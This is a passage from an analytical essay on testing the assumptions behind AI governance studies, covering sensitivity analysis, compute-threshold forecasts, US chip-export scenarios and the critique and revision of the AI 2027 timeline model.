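The group treats a plausible success story as a minimum requirement and compares it to the blueprint that a builder submits with a bid. A client wouldn't award a contract for a blueprint alone, but might reasonably refuse to consider a bid without one. It also warns that a reader can't tell which details of a story the conclusion depends on, and may argue about trivial ones. It adds that writers may become more confident while remaining confused about parts they skipped, and that people tend to judge a future more likely once they have imagined it vividly.

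A commenter objected to the equilibrium test because some leaders act from ego or whim rather than in their country's interest. The group says in a footnote that actors don't always behave optimally, but that the writer should explain why when they don't. That is a reasonable answer, but it means the writer needs a theory of each leader's mistakes as well as their interests.

Writers also need other people to scrutinise their work. A reviewer still found that Plan A lacked a procedure for settling disputes, but could point to a particular dispute only because the group had written one.

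### How far can anyone trust the results?

The range an analyst chooses for each input is itself an assumption. Suppose the analyst considers g = 1.5 too optimistic and g = 16 irrelevant, and keeps only the two middle columns of the table. The first-order index of g then falls from 0.67 to 0.23, and that of the number of hidden chips rises from 0.21 to 0.73, so the ranking of the two inputs reverses although the formula is the same. Keeping an input fixed is also a choice of range, the narrowest possible. With 100,000 hidden chips and g = 1.5, the pause falls short of ten years if C is more than about 27% below the value in the table, and nobody knows C that accurately.

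The best reply is to publish the indices alongside break-even values, which don't depend on the ranges. A pause with 100,000 hidden chips needs g to be below 1.55, whatever range the analyst considers plausible. Analysts can also repeat the calculation with the ranges their critics prefer to see whether the disagreement matters.

Inputs may also be correlated. In the 10,000 and 1 million rows of the first two columns, the pause lasts ten years in just one of the four combinations. If each value has a 50% chance and the inputs are independent, the chance of a ten-year pause is 25%. But a government determined to cheat might both hide more chips and pay for more efficiency research. If the two high values always occurred together, and so did the two low ones, the chance would be 50%. If governments instead hid more chips to compensate for slow progress, the chance could fall to zero. Correlation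 also means that Sobol indices lose their simple interpretation, because the inputs share some of the variance and there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

Analysts can partly address this by sampling only combinations that could plausibly occur together. The numbers in the table are correct either way, because correlation affects how likely each combination is, not what happens in it. So finding the conditions under which a plan fails requires less knowledge of correlation than estimating how likely it is to fail. Density and coverage are less robust than break-even values because they are calculated from counts of runs, which depend on how the analyst sampled.

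Omitted assumptions are a harder problem, because no test can vary something the model leaves out. For example, the formula has no term for chips wearing out, but losing a fifth of them each year would extend the 10.8-year pause to 24 years. That gain of about 13 years is more than twice the gain from finding nine-tenths of the chips.

Analysts can respond by building several versions of a model and treating the choice between them as another uncertain input. Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues recommend this as part of their advice to vary mathematical relationships too. Assumption hunting helps analysts decide which versions to build. Neither method can deal with an omission that nobody thinks of. Dewar and colleagues concede that planners can never know whether they have found every important assumption, but argue that the list becomes more complete each time they repeat the exercise.

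Political factors may be hard to express as numbers. A model can include the share of chips that inspectors find, but a president's willingness to trust a rival has no obvious unit. Analysts who leave politics out because they can't measure it are usually still assuming a value for it without saying so.

An American dispute over terrorism insurance shows how an assumption can affect a conclusion. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress promised to cover part of insurers' losses from very large attacks if they offered terrorism insurance. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. They could not predict how much a future Congress would pay uninsured property owners after an attack, so they assumed it would pay nothing.

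RAND's analysts couldn't predict this either, so they varied the compensation from 0 to 100% of uninsured losses. They ran their model on thousands of combinations of 17 inputs and found that the two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would pay. Renewing the law saved taxpayers money at almost any level of compensation above zero, so the official verdict had depended on a political assumption at the extreme end of its range. Lempert and colleagues say that the analysis contributed significantly to the debate, in which Congress chose renewal. That claim needs some caution because they are describing their own organisation's work, but the reversal of the verdict depends only on the calculation.

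This works because compensation has a natural scale. Where an institution has no such scale, an analyst can test whether each necessary part exists instead of scoring it. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) applied this kind of test to 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia, using 15 scenarios in which an AI system first assists a person, then acts on the person's behalf, and finally acts with little supervision. For each university and scenario, Poudyal asked whether the documents gave somebody the authority to decide, criteria for the decision, a procedure and a way to review it. A strong answer on one point could not make up for the absence of another.

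Of the 75 cases, 55 had no clear route to an accountable decision. The documents provided a route in 16 of the 25 cases where AI only assisted, in four where it acted on somebody's behalf, and in none where it acted mostly alone. In 50 cases the documents named a responsible role but didn't give it adequate criteria or an adequate process. Poudyal coded every case alone, and documents can't show what a university would do in practice. But the method finds the point at which an institution's arrangements stop working, which is a kind of break-even value. Somebody could apply it to the draft rules of an AI inspectorate.

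Governments and companies could also reduce the guesswork about how they would respond to a crisis. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends RDM for frontier AI and proposes a registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for specified scenarios. Each plan would state what would trigger a response, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. An organisation might still fail to act, so Mengesha suggests that it could post a bond that it would lose if it broke its promise. Analysts could then test a written commitment instead of relying on an assumption about political will, though rival governments would probably be reluctant to file their real plans.

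## What happened when analysts varied the assumptions of published AI models?

A regulator that licenses AI models above a compute threshold needs to know how many models the threshold will cover. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that number to 2028, then changed several assumptions to see how much it changed. They used the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the Biden administration issued in its last days.

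### How many models would a threshold cover?

The forecast starts with the total compute used for AI, sets aside a share for training models that companies release, and divides that share between large and small models. Kumar and Manning had two conflicting sources for the growth of total compute. Training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models grew 6.3x a year from 2017 to 2023, while a forecast written for the scenario *AI 2027* gave 3.4x. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, a choice they call subjective, which comes to about 4.1x a year.

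In 1,000 runs of the forecasting model, the median was 165 AI models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, up from 23 at the end of 2024. For AI models above 10²⁶ FLOP, the median was 81, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148. The table shows how the 10²⁵ FLOP forecast changes under different assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Median above 10²⁵ FLOP, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (base case) | 165 | 103–306 |
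| The largest run tends to take a bigger share of training compute | 137 | 88–287 |
| 90% of the weight on the slower growth rate | 150 | 88–268 |
| Equal weight on both growth rates | 195 | 115–363 |
| 70–90% of all compute goes to training, instead of 30–40% | 221 | 132–380 |
| Smaller models get a much larger share | 359 | 205–637 |

Growth rates, though disputed, matter less than how developers divide compute between large and small models. The last row may also correct for a known bias. Epoch AI's database includes only notable models, such as expensive or widely cited ones, so it misses many smaller ones. Kumar and Manning therefore expect their median to be too low.

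The figure of 221 comes from a set of results that also appears for another test, a milder shift of compute towards smaller models, so one of the two entries is presumably a misprint. The results probably belong to the test that doubled the share of compute for training, because they start from 46 models at the end of 2024, double the base case, as that change should produce. But Epoch AI had counted only 24 models by then, so this version of the forecast starts too high.

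No test combines these changes. The count would probably rise further if developers both used more compute for training and put more of it into smaller models.

As a check, Kumar and Manning used the model to estimate the counts for 2020 to 2023, and all 24 true values fell inside its 90% intervals. This is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because they had taken its parameters from data that included those years.

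They also counted models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, a threshold regulators could use that would rise as training runs grew. The median was 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. These figures cover only each year's new models, while the fixed-threshold figures are running totals, so the gap between them is smaller than it first appears. Subtracting the previous year's median total from each year's gives roughly 22 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028.

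In this model, growth in compute can't change the number of models above a moving threshold. If total training compute doubles, the largest run and the threshold double too. The count depends instead on the largest run's share of the total. In Kumar and Manning's worked example, a share of 50% allows about five models within a factor of ten of the largest, and a share of 5% allows about 56. They expect more developers to reach the largest scale, but they draw this share from the same range every year, so the steady count largely reflects an assumption about how concentrated the industry stays. The actual count was less steady, at 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

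Suppose that overseeing one model takes half a staff-year (an invented figure). Under the fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a regulator would need 12 people at the end of 2024. At the end of 2028 it would need 83 on the median forecast, or about 320 at the top of the range in the table's last row. If it used the moving threshold and oversaw only each year's new models, it would need about eight people in 2028, or 18 at the top of the range.

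The moving threshold lightens the workload, but it exempts models as the largest runs grow, including models that would have been among the largest a few years earlier. Kumar and Manning note that the choice of threshold depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from how it compares with the leading models. If training efficiency keeps rising, the exempt models will also keep getting more capable.

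These figures aren't forecasts of the EU's actual caseload. The Act doesn't cover models that developers offer only outside the EU, and it may not cover image and video generators. But companies that modify a large model may have duties of their own. The EU can also change the threshold.

### How much of its lead would the US keep?

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compared American chip-export policies by how much new AI compute the US and China would each obtain in 2026. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, by Adamson, Khan and colleagues, estimates that the US would obtain 31 times as much as China if it banned all AI chip exports there and nobody smuggled any. If it allowed sales of the B30A, a rumoured version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for the Chinese market, the ratio would fall below four. In the most aggressive scenario, in which other American companies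 sell comparable chips too, China would obtain 1.1 times as much as the US.

More exports mean a smaller American lead in each scenario, but the size of the lead varies widely, and in the last scenario the US has no lead. The claim that the US can sell advanced chips and stay ahead is therefore true in some scenarios and false in another, depending largely on how many chips China buys.

The institute's follow-up, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), considers exports of the older H100 and H200 at different quantities. Shortly after it appeared, Semafor reported that the Commerce Department would allow H200 sales. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the real question was whether the US would sell China a few hundred thousand chips of this class or several million. It cited the institute's estimate that, without restrictions, China would probably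 buy more than 2 million in a year.

A rough calculation shows why quantity matters so much. If the US obtains 15 million H100e in a year, an invented figure, a ratio of 31 leaves China with about 480,000. The table adds legal sales, counting each chip as one H100e. In the middle column, factories make extra chips for China. In the last, every chip sold to China is one that an American customer doesn't get, the extreme version of a possibility that Adamson and colleagues raise.

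| Chips sold to China | US lead if supply expands | US lead if supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31× | 31× |
| 300,000 | 19× | 19× |
| 2 million | 6.0× | 5.2× |
| 5 million | 2.7× | 1.8× |

Whether factories can expand production makes little difference until sales reach several million chips. If supply expands, the break-even value for a tenfold lead is about a million chips.

The assumption about smuggling has a large effect on the first row. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China in 2025 was 480,000 H100e. Smuggling the same number again would double China's supply in the example and cut the American lead from 31 times to about 16 times, but it would barely affect the bottom row. A ban looks much less effective after allowing for smuggling, though it still leaves a bigger lead than large legal sales do.

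These ratios describe one year's supply. According to Epoch AI, China already had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, so a 31-fold lead in new chips would not mean a 31-fold lead in total compute.

*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, published by AI Frontiers, describes American rules from January 2026 that began to manage the volume of chip sales, but argues that current controls do not protect America's relative lead. It notes that Nvidia's H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's best chip. A rule based only on how far a chip is behind Nvidia's newest would not account for that difference.

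### The model behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI becoming superintelligent in 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that its timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing. A separate forecasting model supported the date. It estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply.

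One version of the model extends a trend measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times people on a set of software tasks and measures how often an AI succeeds at tasks of each length. An 80% time horizon of one hour means that the AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a person an hour. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months. They gave much of the weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

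In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, which began by turning that description into an equation. If the first doubling takes T₀ months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take:

t = (T₀ / α) × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)

As n grows, t approaches T₀ / α, which is 45 months with the values above. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, whatever the starting horizon. Another reader had tried starting the model from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. Using the equation alone, that change delays a ten-year horizon by only about eight months.

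The forecast is much more sensitive to α, which the original model fixed at 10% with no uncertainty. The table shows the equation's results for the two horizons that the main forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need. It assumes a 2,000-hour working year and leaves out the model's other steps.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Months to a horizon of 1.5 months | Months to a horizon of ten years |
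|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 73 |
| 5% | 36 | 51 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 |

When α is 10%, the forecasters' 80-fold disagreement about the horizon changes the date by less than eight months, but when α is 0%, it changes the date by more than two years. So fixing α also concealed how much the disagreement about the horizon mattered. Lifland later added uncertainty about α.

The shape of the curve is also an assumption. To illustrate this, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend as consistent with METR's data, without endorsing any of them. The fastest reached both horizons in mid-2026, METR's long-run trend reached them in 2031 and 2035, and a curve that levelled off never reached them. The fastest curve was evidently wrong, because in August 2026 the group was still forecasting when AI would automate coding. Since titotal drew the curves, the trend has been closer to one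 that extends the faster progress of 2024 and 2025 than to METR's long-run trend.

### What did the corrections change?

In its response to titotal's critique, the AI Futures Project rejected most of the objections but admitted several mistakes. One was in the code for how much AI speeds up AI research. When titotal ran that part backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while one forecaster's own estimate was 3% to 30%. The group traced this largely to a bug, and found that fixing it would delay the median forecast by nine months. It also conceded that it had not checked the model against past data before publishing it.

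The corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few small ones of the group's own, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder in this version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. They also lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

This result partly supports both sides. The median moved by more than two years, so it was never precise, as titotal had argued. But the group had presented 2027 as plausible, not certain, and a government that would prepare for a 55% chance should probably also prepare for a 30% chance.

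The group and titotal still disagree about the superexponential curve. The group argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. It also thinks the skills needed for very long tasks overlap, so progress should speed up as tasks get longer. In hindsight, it would have given the curve more than its original 45% weight. In titotal's view, an infinite horizon makes little sense and the group had no good evidence for this particular curve. The group's argument gives a reason to expect growth to outpace steady doubling eventually, but it doesn't establish when that starts or that each doubling should be 10% shorter than the last.

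*The practical value of flawed models* effectively removed the curve by setting its probability to roughly zero in the published code. According to Lifland, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would then be significantly lower but still above 10%.

Corrections can also make a forecast earlier. The group says that correcting some key parameters in Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff, which influenced its own model, would move the median date for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

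The group replaced its model around the end of 2025. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work.

New data, including METR's updated measurements and results for newer models, accounted for part of the change. Kokotajlo also lowered two of his estimates because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him: the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to four, and the 80% time horizon an automated coder needs, from three years to one. The group does not say how much each change contributed.

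A simple exponential gives a rough idea of how much each change matters. At the old doubling time, growing from a horizon of one working hour to one of three years takes about 69 months. Reducing the required horizon to one year saves about nine months, and shortening the doubling time instead saves about 19. Making both changes saves 25, slightly less than the sum, because the shorter requirement leaves fewer doublings to speed up. The group's model is more complicated, so its proportions will differ, but a judgement about how long a task must be can evidently move the date by months.

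In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead slightly shortened their timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They were also somewhat more confident, because they had added forecasting methods based on how much AI speeds up work and on company revenue. Agreement between methods is stronger evidence than another run of the same model, unless the same person's judgement settles the uncertain inputs in all of them.

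### How long would governments have?

In a governance scenario, institutions must be ready before the systems they are meant to control. If the scenario's date for those systems comes from a forecast, the forecast limits how long governments have to pass laws, hire inspectors and develop verification technology.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo's old median date was about 43 months away and his new one about 26. A delay as long as Europe's 16-month postponement of its high-risk AI rules would have taken a little over a third of the first period, but more than 60% of the second. Harack and colleagues think states need five years of serious effort before they could verify what data centres compute, which is longer than either period.

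A median is a poor deadline, however, because the event has a 50% chance of coming sooner. A better measure is the probability that an institution will be ready in time. Under the original *AI 2027* figures, an inspectorate due to be ready at the end of 2027 would have about a 45% chance of being ready before a superhuman coder arrived. Under the corrected figures, that chance rises to about 70%, although nothing about the inspectorate has changed.

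An automated coder is only a milestone on the way to more dangerous systems, so an institution that isn't ready when one arrives might still be useful. A policy that slows AI would also delay that arrival, but the extra time would only help institutions that governments build after the slowdown begins, and something must already be in place to begin it.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest setting triggers for reassessment in advance, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. These triggers work much like Dewar's signposts. They only help if governments can still act quickly when one is reached.

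### How often does anyone check?

Sarma and colleagues reviewed expert surveys, prediction markets, compute-based models and scenarios. They found that the field's most influential models have not been independently validated, and that too few forecasts have known outcomes to show how accurate forecasters are. They recommend that people who are independent of the organisations being forecast should challenge the core assumptions, publish transparent sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with what happens.

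The definition of the milestone can shift a forecast by decades. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Changing how the survey framed the question could move an answer by 10 to 15 years.

The review states that it largely assumes continued investment and technical progress, and it does not develop a scenario in which they stall. It also discloses that language models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text. The researchers directed the work, checked the references and corrected errors, which included invented citations and overstated confidence. They noticed no consistent bias but acknowledged that the models might share blind spots. This is a reason to check important claims against their original sources, especially because the review covers the progress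 of those same companies, but it doesn't discredit the findings.

Outsiders do sometimes check these models. The critics of *AI 2027* could test its model because the group had published the code and offered to pay for criticism. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that a METR researcher built a simplified version of the group's newer model. This is a useful check on the model's structure but a less useful one on its data, since both organisations rely on METR's measurements.

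Nobody appears to have counted how many AI governance studies test their assumptions. Sarma and colleagues did not, and they say their paper is not a systematic review. Kumar and Manning varied several inputs to a forecast, but it was a forecast of the number of models, not of whether a law would work. The British government's scenarios vary six factors and hold others fixed, while *AI 2040* gives ranges for some quantities but follows one main course of events. These examples suggest that analysts test technical quantities more often than institutional ones, but they are too few, and too far from a random sample, to give a rate. To estimate one, researchers would need to take a proper sample of studies and record which assumptions each one states, which it varies and whether its conclusion changes. Narayanan and colleagues did something like the first of these three checks for five American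 proposals.
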